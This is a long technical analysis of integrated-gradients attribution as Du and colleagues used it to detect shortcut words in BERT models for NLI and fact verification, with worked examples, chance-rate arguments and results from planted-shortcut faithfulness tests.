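The two scores add up to 0.8, as completeness requires, and each includes half of the 0.6 that the words produce together. With m = 50, the average of k/m is 0.51 instead of 0.5, so the approximate scores are 0.506 and 0.306, and their sum is 1.5% too high.

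A different function, G(a, b) = 0.5a + 0.3b, produces exactly the same IG scores at this input. In G, the second word adds 0.3 whether or not the first is present. If the second word is "not", G behaves like a model that adds a fixed amount for every negation, while F behaves like one that takes account of what the word negates. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain interactions between features, and these interactions distinguish the proper use of a negation from a lexical shortcut.

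### From a vector to one score per word

In a real model, a word is a vector of hundreds of numbers, and IG produces a score for each number. The simplest way to get a single score for the word is to add these scores, keeping their signs. Completeness still holds, because the word scores add up to the change in the output. A word raised the output if its total is positive and lowered it if the total is negative.

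The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the output. The norms of all the words also generally don't add up to the change in the output.

Du and colleagues used an L2 norm, but it is unclear what they applied it to. Their formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, as IG should. In their description of the method, however, the norm reduces each word's vector of gradients to one value, and they don't mention the multiplication. Whether the norm comes before or after the multiplication matters, as an example using three invented words with two-number vectors shows.

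| Word | Input minus baseline | Average gradient | IG scores | Signed sum | Norm of the IG scores | Norm of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| B | 2, 1 | −0.3, 0.6 | −0.6, 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.6, −0.4 | −0.3, −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different word first. The signed sums add up to 0.3, the actual change in the output. The norms of the IG scores add up to 1.84, but a probability can't change by more than 1. Word B has the largest norm even though its two effects cancel exactly.

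A norm can still be useful for finding shortcuts even though it discards the sign. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts and found that the L2 norm of plain gradients located them well in BERT, while a signed average of the gradients located them poorly.

### The set-up of Du and colleagues

Du and colleagues placed the same classifier on top of two encoders, BERT-base (12 layers) and DistilBERT (40% fewer parameters). The classifier begins with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the encoder's vectors once in each direction and has a hidden state of 150 numbers. Max pooling then keeps the highest value in each dimension across all positions. Two more layers, with 100 and 3 outputs, lead to the probabilities of the three labels.

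They computed the attributions with an all-zero baseline and m = 50. The output F was the probability of the correct label, even for examples that the model got wrong. This complicates their reading of the national savings example, where they blamed the number 18 for the model's error. The model gave entailment a probability of 0.67, so the correct label, contradiction, had a probability of at most 0.33. If they scored this example as they describe, the attributions are for the probability of contradiction. A large norm at "18" means that the vector there strongly affected this probability. The number may have lowered it, as they suggest, or raised it and so helped the model toward the right answer.

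Using probabilities also affects IG more than it affects plain gradients. Points along the path where the probability changes quickly contribute most to the average, and points where it is close to 0 or 1 contribute little. This fits a finding by Bastings and colleagues, who compared probabilities with logits and saw a clear difference only for IG.

### Scores for context-mixed vectors

Du and colleagues ran IG only through the classifier. The classifier's inputs were the 768-number vectors produced by the encoder, although their formula describes the inputs as word embeddings. The encoder had already combined each word with information from the rest of both texts, so the score at a word's position may reflect information about other words.

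In one of their examples, the premise is that a factual record provided important context for a legal question, and the hypothesis is "the record gave no context regarding the legal question". The model correctly predicted contradiction. Suppose that this prediction depended entirely on the word "no", and let n be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose also that the encoder leaves a signal of 0.3n in the vector at "no" and puts 0.7n into the vector at "record", the subject of the negated sentence. The classifier then adds the two signals and outputs n.

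With a zero baseline, integrated gradients (IG) through the classifier alone gives a score of 0.7 to "record" and 0.3 to "no". IG through the whole model, starting from the original embeddings, would give 1 to "no" and 0 to "record".

The scores from the classifier satisfy every axiom if the inputs are the encoder's vectors, but not if the inputs are the words. Replacing "record" with another noun would not change the output in this example, yet "record" receives most of the credit, which violates sensitivity. A second encoder could leave the entire signal at "no". The model as a whole would still give the same output for every sentence, but the scores would be 1 for "no" and 0 for "record", which violates implementation invariance.

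In this case the method would hide a shortcut, since "no" is probably near the top of the LMI ranking for contradiction and "record" is probably in the tail. Conversely, a high score at "the" or at a full stop could wrongly suggest reliance on a trivial word if the vector there contains information from nouns and verbs. BERT also processes both texts as one sequence, so the vector of a word in the hypothesis may contain information from the premise. A high score in the hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the premise.

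Brunner, Liu and colleagues (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019) measured how much mixing occurs in pre-trained BERT-base. They used 408 sentence pairs with an average length of 58 tokens, the words and word fragments that BERT reads. For each vector inside the model, they computed the gradients with respect to every input token and expressed the size of each as a share of the total. A token's median share in its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. An equal split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so a vector still depends far more on its own token than on an average one. In the last two layers, however, another token had a larger share than the token itself in 30% of cases.

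These figures apply most directly to Du and colleagues' first training pass, when they kept the pre-trained encoder fixed. The five later passes may have increased or reduced the mixing.

More reassuringly, a linear map that Brunner and colleagues trained to recover the original tokens from the last layer's vectors identified 93% of them. Most of the information a vector took in from other tokens also came from nearby ones, so a misplaced score would often fall on a word near the right one. But a vector can be recognisable as "record" and still affect the prediction through the information it contains about "no".

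*GlobEnc* (2022), which proposes another way to trace contributions through an encoder, cites earlier work in which each layer's output for a token depended mainly on that token's own representation. This can be consistent with the 10.7% figure because small amounts of mixing accumulate across layers. If every layer kept 83% of a vector's content, only about 11% of the original would be left after twelve layers.

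Running IG through the encoder as well would assign the scores to the words themselves, but it would take much more computation. With 50 steps for each of the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI, it would require about 19.6 million passes through the full network. In the method of Du and colleagues, the encoder runs once for each pair and only the small classifier runs 50 times.

### The choice of baseline

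IG scores also depend on the baseline. In the worked example, a baseline of (1, 0) would give the first word a score of 0 and the second 0.6, while a baseline of (0, 1) would give them 0.8 and 0. All of these scores are correct, but each set compares the input with a different baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero and no signal of its own. In NLI, the output cannot be close to zero for all three labels, because their probabilities add up to 1. At best, the baseline gives each label a probability of one third, and the signed scores for a confident correct prediction then add up to about 0.67. If the baseline gave "neutral" a probability of 0.9, the scores for a confident neutral prediction would add up to only about 0.1. Du and colleagues do not report what their models predicted for the zero baseline.

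For text, Sundararajan and colleagues favour the zero vector as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of length zero represents a completely unimportant word. They accept that the zero vector does not correspond to any valid input.

This argument applies to the embeddings that enter a network, not to the vectors that Du and colleagues used. BERT's final operation rescales every output vector to a standard spread, so the vectors have roughly similar lengths whether or not the word matters. The encoder also never produces a vector close to zero in normal use. The classifier therefore wasn't trained on inputs like those near the start of the path, and its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real sentences.

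The same concern applies to larger models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested IG with a zero baseline on six open language models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. A larger fall indicates a better attribution method. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, IG was clearly better than the gradient times the input in one, clearly worse in six and practically equal in five.

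Liu and colleagues suspect that the path is partly responsible. Near the zero baseline, the models direct much of their attention to a few tokens regardless of content, which distorts the gradients. When they replaced removed tokens with padding (the filler that brings texts to equal length) instead of zeros, IG was no longer at a disadvantage on the Gemma models but remained behind on both Llama models.

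*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models, reports a better result for IG. It was more reliable than plain gradients and than an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input. Neither of these methods multiplies the gradient by the input, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

Several studies replace the zero vector with a token that stands for missing text. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, replaces the user's words with a padding token and leaves the surrounding template unchanged. For their translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues similarly kept the start and end markers and set everything else to zero. Du and colleagues don't mention doing this for the markers in BERT's input.

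Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that none of these substitutes represents absence unless the model has learned to treat it that way. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learned to reconstruct text in which a mask token replaced anywhere from almost none to almost all of the words, so they use the mask token as the baseline for IG. Most language models learn only to predict the next token from complete text, so a zero vector or a padding token is just an unfamiliar input to them.

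*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in the input to large language models with a special mask token and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. If a model was not trained with that token, the argument of Madsen and colleagues suggests that such artefacts would occur, and their argument seems the stronger of the two. Even for Steerling-8B, their argument covers only the two ends of the path. The points in between are blends of the mask embedding and a word's embedding, which the model did not encounter in training.

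BERT falls between these cases. It was pretrained on masked text, but with at most 15% of the tokens hidden at a time, so a baseline that masks the entire input is far from anything in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning normally uses no mask tokens. Even so, when Bastings and colleagues applied IG to BERT with logits, the mask token was generally a better baseline than the zero vector.

A comparable baseline for the classifier of Du and colleagues would be the encoder's actual output for a fully masked pair of sentences. They report results only for the zero baseline, so it is unclear how often another baseline would have ranked a different word first.

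## Whether models rely on words at the head of the ranking

Before Du and colleagues, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients (IG) to look for models that depend on the wrong words. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, they applied IG to three question answering systems, then changed the questions to check whether the systems depended on the words with high scores.

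### Generic words in question answering

One of the systems answers questions about images with 61.1% accuracy. Mudrakarta and colleagues used the same image with an empty question as the baseline, so the IG scores reflect only the question's effect on the prediction. They excluded questions for which the system gave the same answer when the question was empty, because IG scores mean little when the input and the baseline give the same prediction.

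The highest-scoring words were mostly generic, such as "there", "what", "how" and "doing", while informative nouns often scored very low. The system correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. But it gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then ranked words by how often each had the top score in a question, and deleted all but the highest-ranked words from every question. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% of that accuracy with no question at all, so most of what it kept with "color" came from the image and not from the word.

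Another test used prefixes that add nothing to a question. Three contained words with high scores, and three controls contained words with low scores.

| High-scoring prefix | Accuracy | Control prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% | tell me | 51.3% |
| in not many words | 32.5% | answer this | 55.7% |
| what is the answer to | 31.7% | answer this for me | 49.8% |
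| All three combined | 19% | All three combined | 46.9% |

In the combined figures, a question presumably counts as correct only if the system answers it correctly with each of the three prefixes. The high-scoring prefixes are longer on average, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy. Length can't explain all of it, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and accuracy differs by 17.3 points between them.

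Words with low scores also tended to have little effect on the system's answers. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "copyrights" or "tweet", 75.6% of the originally correct answers stayed the same.

The other two systems gave similar results. The accuracy of a system that answers questions about tables fell from 33.5% to 3.3% with four high-scoring phrases combined, but only to 27.1% with low-scoring ones. Deleting stop words from its questions reduced accuracy to 28.5%. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose these stop words by hand because standard lists such as NLTK's include words like "after", which can decide the answer to "who ranked right after Turkey?". Du and colleagues later referred to the NLTK list when describing the uninformative words in the head.

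The remaining system finds answers in a passage, and each of 1,000 attempts to mislead it added a sentence to that passage. The attempts failed 63% of the time when the added sentence left out a noun or adjective from the question with a high IG score, and 40% of the time otherwise. IG scores therefore helped to predict which attempts would succeed.

All three systems are older than BERT, so the results provide little evidence about the models that Du and colleagues studied. The method is still useful as a comparison because it tests whether a system keeps its high score when the words change.

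### How often high-scoring words fall in the head

For every training example, Du and colleagues took the words with the highest IG scores and checked whether any of them was in the head, the top 5% of words in the training data ranked by local mutual information (LMI) with a label. The table shows the share of examples where BERT-base had at least one such word.

| Words checked | MNLI | FEVER |
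|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| Either of the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Any of the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

The highest-scoring word was in the tail in about three quarters of the MNLI examples and nine tenths of the FEVER examples. In more than two thirds of the FEVER examples, none of the top three words was in the head. These results seem to contradict Du and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely heavily on the head and usually ignore the tail.

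In the table, counting the runner-up as well as the top word raised the MNLI figure by 26.0 points, so the runner-up was in the head in at least 26.0% of examples, compared with 25.3% for the top word. In FEVER, the runner-up was in the head in at least 16.1% of examples, compared with 10.8% for the top word. In both datasets, the runner-up was more likely than the top word to be a head word, the opposite of what we would expect if a model concentrated on head words.

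Du and colleagues turned the comparison into an indicator, u, for each training example:

uᵢ = 1 if the word with the highest or second-highest IG score in example i is in the head, and uᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The average of u is therefore 0.513 for MNLI and 0.269 for FEVER. The indicator doesn't depend on how high the scores are, whether the model's answer was right, or whether the head word matters to the meaning of the sentence.

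Du and colleagues name "only" among the shortcut words to which their models gave high scores. In an MNLI example, the premise is "hellenistic and roman periods", the hypothesis is "only the hellenistic period", and the model predicted contradiction. A careful reader would also rely on "only" here, because that word makes the two texts conflict.

In a FEVER example, the claim is that *Down with Love* is only a book, and the evidence describes it as a 2003 novel. The model predicted with a probability of 0.99 that the evidence refutes the claim. Nothing in the evidence contradicts the claim, so "only" does look like a shortcut here. If "only" is among the top two words in both examples and in the head for both labels, u is 1 for both.

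### From match rates to a preference

To conclude from the match rates that models prefer shortcuts, Du and colleagues need three premises:

1. The words with the highest IG scores are the words on which the model relied most.
2. These words fall in the head more often than they would if the model had no preference for head words.
3. Words in the head contribute little to the meaning that the model should judge.

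The premise about IG scores is uncertain here because Du and colleagues scored the encoder's output vectors, which mix information from several words. The premise about meaning is false for words like "not" and "only", though it may hold for many of the other words at the head of the ranking.

The match rates are meant to establish the remaining premise, that high-scoring words fall in the head unusually often, but they can't do so without the rate expected by chance, which Du and colleagues don't report. A match rate of 25.3% would be strong evidence if a randomly chosen word were in the head 5% of the time, but no evidence if it were there 30% of the time.

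The head contains 5% of the vocabulary, in which "the" and "vacant" each count once. But LMI favours common words, which take up far more of a text than rare ones, so the head should cover much more than 5% of a typical text. The chance rate should therefore be well above 5%.

### What random choice would produce

Suppose eight of an input's 20 words are in the head. A randomly chosen word is in the head with probability 8/20, or 40%. Two random words are both outside the head with probability (12/20) × (11/19), or 35%, so at least one is in the head 65% of the time. For three words, the figure is 81%. Picking words at random would therefore produce higher match rates than Du and colleagues found in either dataset.

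This example is invented, and the true share of head words is probably lower than 40%. The table shows how the results change with that share.

| Source of the words | Top word | Either of two | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 8 of 20 in the head | 40% | 65% | 81% |
| Random, 6 of 20 in the head | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| IG, MNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| IG, FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
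| Random, 2 of 20 in the head | 10% | 19% | 28% |

One reason to expect a lower share is that each label has its own head, and even "the" can't be in all three.

The 100 most common English words make up about half of printed text. If each of them is in the head for one or two of the three labels, then between a third and two thirds of their occurrences would be head words for any one label, or roughly 17% to 33% of the whole text. Less common words in the head would add to this. The MNLI figure of 25.3% for the top word is well within that range.

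The MNLI figures also fit random choice closely. In a long text with 30.2% of its words in the head, random choice would give match rates of 30.2% for one word, 51.3% for two and 66.0% for three. Du and colleagues found the same rates for two and three words, and a lower rate for one. This agreement may be a coincidence, because the real share varies between examples, but it shows that a preference for head words isn't needed to explain their results.

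FEVER is harder to judge. Many words in its claims are names, which mostly belong in the tail, so its chance rate may be lower than MNLI's. The models favour head words if that rate is 5%, but if it is 15%, their top words come from the tail more often than random words would.

### A control that would settle the question

The chance rate is easy to calculate without a model. It is the share of each training example's words that are in the head for its label, averaged over the dataset. If this rate were well below 25.3% for MNLI, the models' top words would be in the head more often than chance predicts.

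The count has to follow the same rules as the original comparison, but Du and colleagues don't say whether a word had to be in the head for the correct label or could be in any of the three heads. If any head counted, nearly every common word would qualify, and the chance rate could exceed half. Punctuation also affects the count, because Du and colleagues include it in the head and it appears in almost every example. The random words should come from the same half of the input as the top word, since the hypothesis and the premise may contain different shares of head words.

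A match rate above chance could also arise because the models favour common words, whether or not those words predict a label. Ranking the words again with shuffled labels would test this, since common words would still fill much of the head. If the models' top words fell in the head of the new ranking just as often, the match would reflect word frequency rather than shortcuts.

### How recent work uses random words

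Comparisons with random words have since become part of some tests of attribution methods. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a procedure around them. It keeps the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, removes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction remains:

NSR = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

NSR stands for normalized score retention, and s is the model's score for its original prediction. NSR is 1 if the kept tokens preserve the full score and 0 if they do no better than an empty input. The procedure then repeats the measurement with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat.

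In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input scores 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty input, so the NSR is 0.22/0.28, or about 0.79. If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. The other four sets do at least as well, so the p-value is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10.

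Comparing the chosen tokens with random sets makes a large difference to the conclusions. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and plain gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When they kept only the chosen tokens, these did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 English test settings. Most of these cases involved gradients, which often gave their highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. For the film review above, the gradients of Llama 3.1 selected "a" and none of the adjectives, and the win rate was 0%. A high score on a function word can therefore result from an error in the attribution method rather than from the model's reliance on that word.

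They also tested IG on BERT-base, including on 417 examples from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. IG was not significantly better than random choice on any of these examples. This result is weaker than it looks because they used only 100 random sets for BERT, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. With their correction for multiple tests, no example can count as significant unless at least 42 of the 417 do. IG could therefore have beaten most random sets in many examples without any of them counting as significant.

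The method of removing tokens also affects the result. For attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. They recommend using both methods and treating any disagreement between the results as uncertainty.

*XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses a simpler comparison. It sets the embedding of the highest-scoring token to zero and measures how much the output changes. It then does the same for 20 randomly drawn tokens and subtracts their average change from the top token's. The draws exclude special markers, formatting labels and punctuation-only tokens. The study doesn't match the random tokens to the top token by meaning or position, so a positive result could still reflect differences in either.

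Both procedures test whether high-scoring words affect the prediction more than random words do. A test of Du and colleagues' claim would draw random words in the same way, but it would compare how often the high-scoring and random words fall in the head of the ranking.

### Preferences of the attribution method

A match rate above chance could also come from the attribution method. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) found in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* that different methods systematically select different classes of words. If IG gave function words high scores regardless of what the model had learned, its top words would often be in the head.

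Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by training models on data with nothing to learn. In one dataset, each input was a random sequence of 20 tokens made up of "the", "table" and full stops, and the labels were random. An unbiased method should then give each of the three tokens the top score about equally often. They trained each model ten times and measured how far the results were from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1.

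For BERT, the departure was 0.03 for IG without multiplication by the input and 0.12 with it. For three tokens, 0.03 corresponds to a split of roughly 36%, 33% and 31%, and 0.12 to roughly 45%, 33% and 22%. The multiplication therefore makes a noticeable difference, but Du and colleagues do not make clear whether they applied it before taking the norm. For ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, the departure was 0.14 without the multiplication and 0.21 with it.

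The same study trained both models to recognise statements about causes, which they did almost perfectly. The attribution methods gave more of their top scores to function words and punctuation in texts without a causal statement, where there was no causal word to select. Something similar could happen in NLI. If a model predicts entailment because it finds no sign of conflict, some word must still receive the highest score, and it may well be a common one.

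### The half of the input with the top word

Du and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring word was usually in the hypothesis for MNLI and in the claim for FEVER.

| Dataset and label | Top word in the hypothesis or claim |
|---|---|
| MNLI, entailment | 75.8% |
| MNLI, contradiction | 94.6% |
| MNLI, neutral | 96.3% |
| FEVER, supported | 99.4% |
| FEVER, refuted | 99.9% |
| FEVER, not enough information | 83.8% |

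This result is much better evidence of a preference than the match rates for the head. Williams and colleagues report that MNLI premises average 22.3 words and tend to be longer than the hypotheses. A randomly chosen word would therefore come from the hypothesis less than half the time, and all three MNLI figures are far above that rate.

A bias toward one end of the input can't explain the pattern either. Kamp, Bakker and Blok found that attributions for BERT tend to favour later positions, which might help explain the MNLI figures, because the hypothesis comes after the premise. But in the FEVER examples Du and colleagues show, the claim comes before the evidence, and the preference for the claim is even stronger.

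Du and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models attend to only one of the two texts. They link this to annotation artifacts, since annotators wrote the hypotheses and claims. The explanation is plausible, but the location of a single word is weak evidence that a model ignores the other text. If a premise of 20 words and a hypothesis of 10 receive equal total credit, the average hypothesis word receives twice as much as the average premise word. The word with the most credit will then usually be in the hypothesis, even though both texts matter equally.

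In their own results on FEVER, a model given both the claim and the evidence was 17.9 points more accurate than one given the claim alone. It must have used the evidence, even though the top-ranked word was almost always in the claim. A better measure would add up the scores in each text, or replace the premise and check whether the prediction changes, as Srikanth and Rudinger did for RoBERTa.

### Later uses of the procedure

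*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) applies the comparison with the head to other tasks, without measuring how often matches would occur by chance. It tests whether models with well-calibrated confidence, whose stated probabilities reflect how often they are right, also rely less on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz compared five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and topic classification. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if its three highest-scoring words matched the head for the predicted label, and their examples suggest that one matching word was enough.

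The share of shortcut predictions ranged from 51.3% for ALBERT on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, to 97.4% for BERT on TREC, a set of questions to be sorted by type. Bihani and Rayz describe all of these rates as above chance, which they put at 50%, but that is not the chance rate for this procedure. If only about 21% of the words in a long text were in the head, three words picked at random would include at least one head word about half the time.

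The chance rate is even higher for short texts. The TREC question "What do bats eat?", which a model misclassified, has only five tokens, including the question mark. If "what" and the question mark are in the head, three tokens chosen at random will include at least one of them 90% of the time. The high rates on TREC may therefore be due more to the length of the questions than to how the models work.

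Bihani and Rayz also applied the procedure to the models before fine-tuning. This is a partial control, because a model that hasn't seen the task's labels can't have learned which words go with them. Yet for some models, especially on CoLA, the share of shortcut predictions was higher before fine-tuning than after. Bihani and Rayz suggest that fine-tuning reduces shortcut learning on CoLA because its words appear in a wide variety of contexts. A simpler explanation is that the procedure produces many matches even when a model has learned no shortcuts from the task.

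The procedure also treats useful words as shortcuts. In "This is awesome!", it flags both the exclamation mark and "awesome". In a dataset of news topics, it flags words like "President" and "Minister", which are common in world news. Bihani and Rayz accept that such words can be genuine cues but argue that the models rely on them too much.

In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Du, dropped the comparison with the head of the ranking and treated the three highest-scoring words in each example as the shortcut words. Every prediction has three highest-scoring words, so every prediction relies on shortcut words by definition. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that "excellent" in a positive film review would count as a shortcut even though it carries the meaning.

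When LMI was calculated afterwards, using only the words that IG had selected from MNLI, the top words for contradiction were "not", "no" and "never". For entailment, they were "the", "and" and "can", with much lower scores. These lists are more informative than a match rate because they show which words IG selects for each label. The contradiction list is consistent with the model relying on negation, either as a shortcut or as part of the meaning. The entailment list could mean that the model had no distinctive word to rely on.

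Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the label from the encoded vectors of the three words. After training on 2,000 MNLI examples, it reached 97.25% accuracy on others, while BERT reached only 84.5% on new MNLI examples with the whole text. The small network's higher accuracy may not mean that three words are enough to predict the label, because it had several advantages. Li and colleagues took its test examples from the training set of the model behind the IG scores, and they chose the three words by their effect on the correct label. If BERT encoded the words as part of the full text, their vectors would also contain information from the rest of the sentence pair.

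## Whether attribution finds a shortcut known to be there

Du and colleagues conclude that a model uses a word when the word correlates with a label in the training data and integrated gradients (IG) gives it a high score. This conclusion holds only if the scores are faithful, meaning they reflect what the model used. A model may ignore a word that correlates with the label, and an attribution method may give a high score to a word the model ignores or a low score to one it depends on.

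Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance which words a model used. When methods disagree about which words those were, some of the methods must be misleading. Bastings and colleagues give the example of a film review that BERT classified by sentiment. The L2 norm of the gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the text, the gradient times the input gave it the lowest, and IG gave it a middling one. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the model had linked the actor's name to a label.

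### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues solved this problem by building a shortcut into the training data. In the simplest version, they added two new words, "#0" and "#1", to the model's vocabulary. They copied random examples from a dataset, inserted one of the words at a random position, and set the label to match the word, whatever the text meant. The copies made the dataset 20% larger.

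They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut, using a test set in which every example contained a planted word that determined its label. As expected, models trained on the mixed data scored close to 100%, with BERT averaging 99.91% and an LSTM 99.95%. Models trained on the original data all scored 50%, also as expected, which shows that nothing else in the examples predicts the label. Adding the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 points, so the models had learned the real task as well.

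Bastings and colleagues tested attribution only after that. For a one-word shortcut, a method's precision is the share of test examples in which it gives the planted word the highest score. The datasets were SST2 (sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (reviews about ten times longer) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments).

| Method | BERT, SST2 | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Toxicity | LSTM, SST2 | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, Toxicity |
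|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline, probabilities | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LIME makes thousands of copies of the text, hides random parts of each, and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. A random ranking would have a precision of 0.06 or less on these datasets. IG does far better on BERT, but it still misses the planted word in 41% to 71% of examples, even though the prediction depends only on that word.

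When IG did not rank the planted word first, it tended to rank it near the bottom. On SST2, the planted word's average rank in BERT was 16. It ranked first in 29% of the examples, so its average rank in the others must have been about 22, which is near the bottom for texts as short as SST2's. The same calculation gives about 255 for IMDB and 55 for Toxicity, roughly twice the ranks expected at random. These low rankings suggest that IG often gave the planted word a large score with the wrong sign.

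BERT's architecture may be responsible. One of its first operations rescales each word's embedding to a standard spread, so halving the embedding doesn't affect anything that follows. If the path to the zero baseline begins before this operation, the output hardly changes until the very end of the path, and the scores are mostly rounding error. This would explain why Bastings and colleagues found exactly the same precision for IG with a zero baseline as for the gradient times the input in all nine BERT tests, whether they used 100 or 1,000 steps and whether they used probabilities or logits.

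### Shortcuts made of two words

Real shortcuts often involve several words. Sentiment classifiers, for example, learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself. Bastings and colleagues imitated this with two artificial shortcuts. In the context shortcut, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third planted word is also present. In the order shortcut, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label. They also scattered single planted words through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one word alone would not reveal the label. For these shortcuts, precision is the average share of the two shortcut words that are among the two highest-scoring words.

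| Model and method | Context, SST2 | Context, IMDB | Context, Toxicity | Order, SST2 | Order, IMDB | Order, Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IG, zero baseline, probabilities | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BERT, L2 norm of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, IG, zero baseline, probabilities | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, L2 norm of the gradient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

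The gradient norm remains excellent on BERT. On the LSTM, it seems to find only one of the two words in most examples, although it found the single planted word in IMDB every time. A method can therefore pass the simplest test but fail a slightly harder one with the same model and dataset.

IG's precision on BERT for the single planted word rose to 0.71 on SST2, 0.99 on IMDB and 0.69 on Toxicity when the baseline was the mask token and the output was logits. With probabilities as the output, precision was 0.48, 0.80 and 0.27, and the Toxicity figure was worse than with the zero baseline. Even the best version of IG did much worse than the gradient norm in most of the tests.

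Planted words are an idealised case because they predict the label perfectly and have no meaning, whereas "not" predicts contradiction imperfectly and often affects the right answer. The results come from one training run per model, and every task assigns one of two labels to a single text. Bastings and colleagues caution that other shortcuts might lead to different outcomes.

### What the results imply for Du and colleagues

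Du and colleagues applied IG to probabilities with a zero baseline, the configuration that did badly on BERT. But their integration path ran only through an LSTM-based classifier on top of BERT, and they reduced each word's vector to its L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues did not test this combination, and their results give some reason to expect it to do well and some reason to expect it to do badly.

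Three points favour Du and colleagues. IG with a zero baseline worked fairly well on the LSTM. Their path begins after the encoder, so the rescaling of BERT's embeddings cannot distort it. If IG's scores mostly have the right size but the wrong sign, taking a norm would correct the error by discarding the sign.

The gradient norm was unreliable on the LSTM that Bastings and colleagues tested, which counts against Du and colleagues. It is also unclear whether Du and colleagues took their norm before or after multiplying by the input. The LSTM read ordinary word embeddings, whereas Du and colleagues' encoder may already have moved a shortcut word's influence to another position.

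So neither the 0.29 nor the 0.99 applies to their study. An easy, direct test would be to plant a word in some MNLI hypotheses, train the same architecture, and count how often the word gets the highest score.

The ranking of the methods also changes from model to model. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model about 70 times the size of BERT-base. They measured the probability of the correct next token after replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, and again after replacing all the other tokens instead. If a method is good, the probability should be low in the first case and high in the second. The table shows the difference between the two probabilities, summarised over several numbers of tokens.

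| Method | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Here IG beats the plain gradient on every dataset, the reverse of the results for BERT. The two studies measure different things. Jantsch and colleagues had no planted word to look for, and texts full of zero vectors are unlike anything the model saw in training. Still, an attribution method's results with BERT are not a sound basis for choosing it for a new model.

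### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

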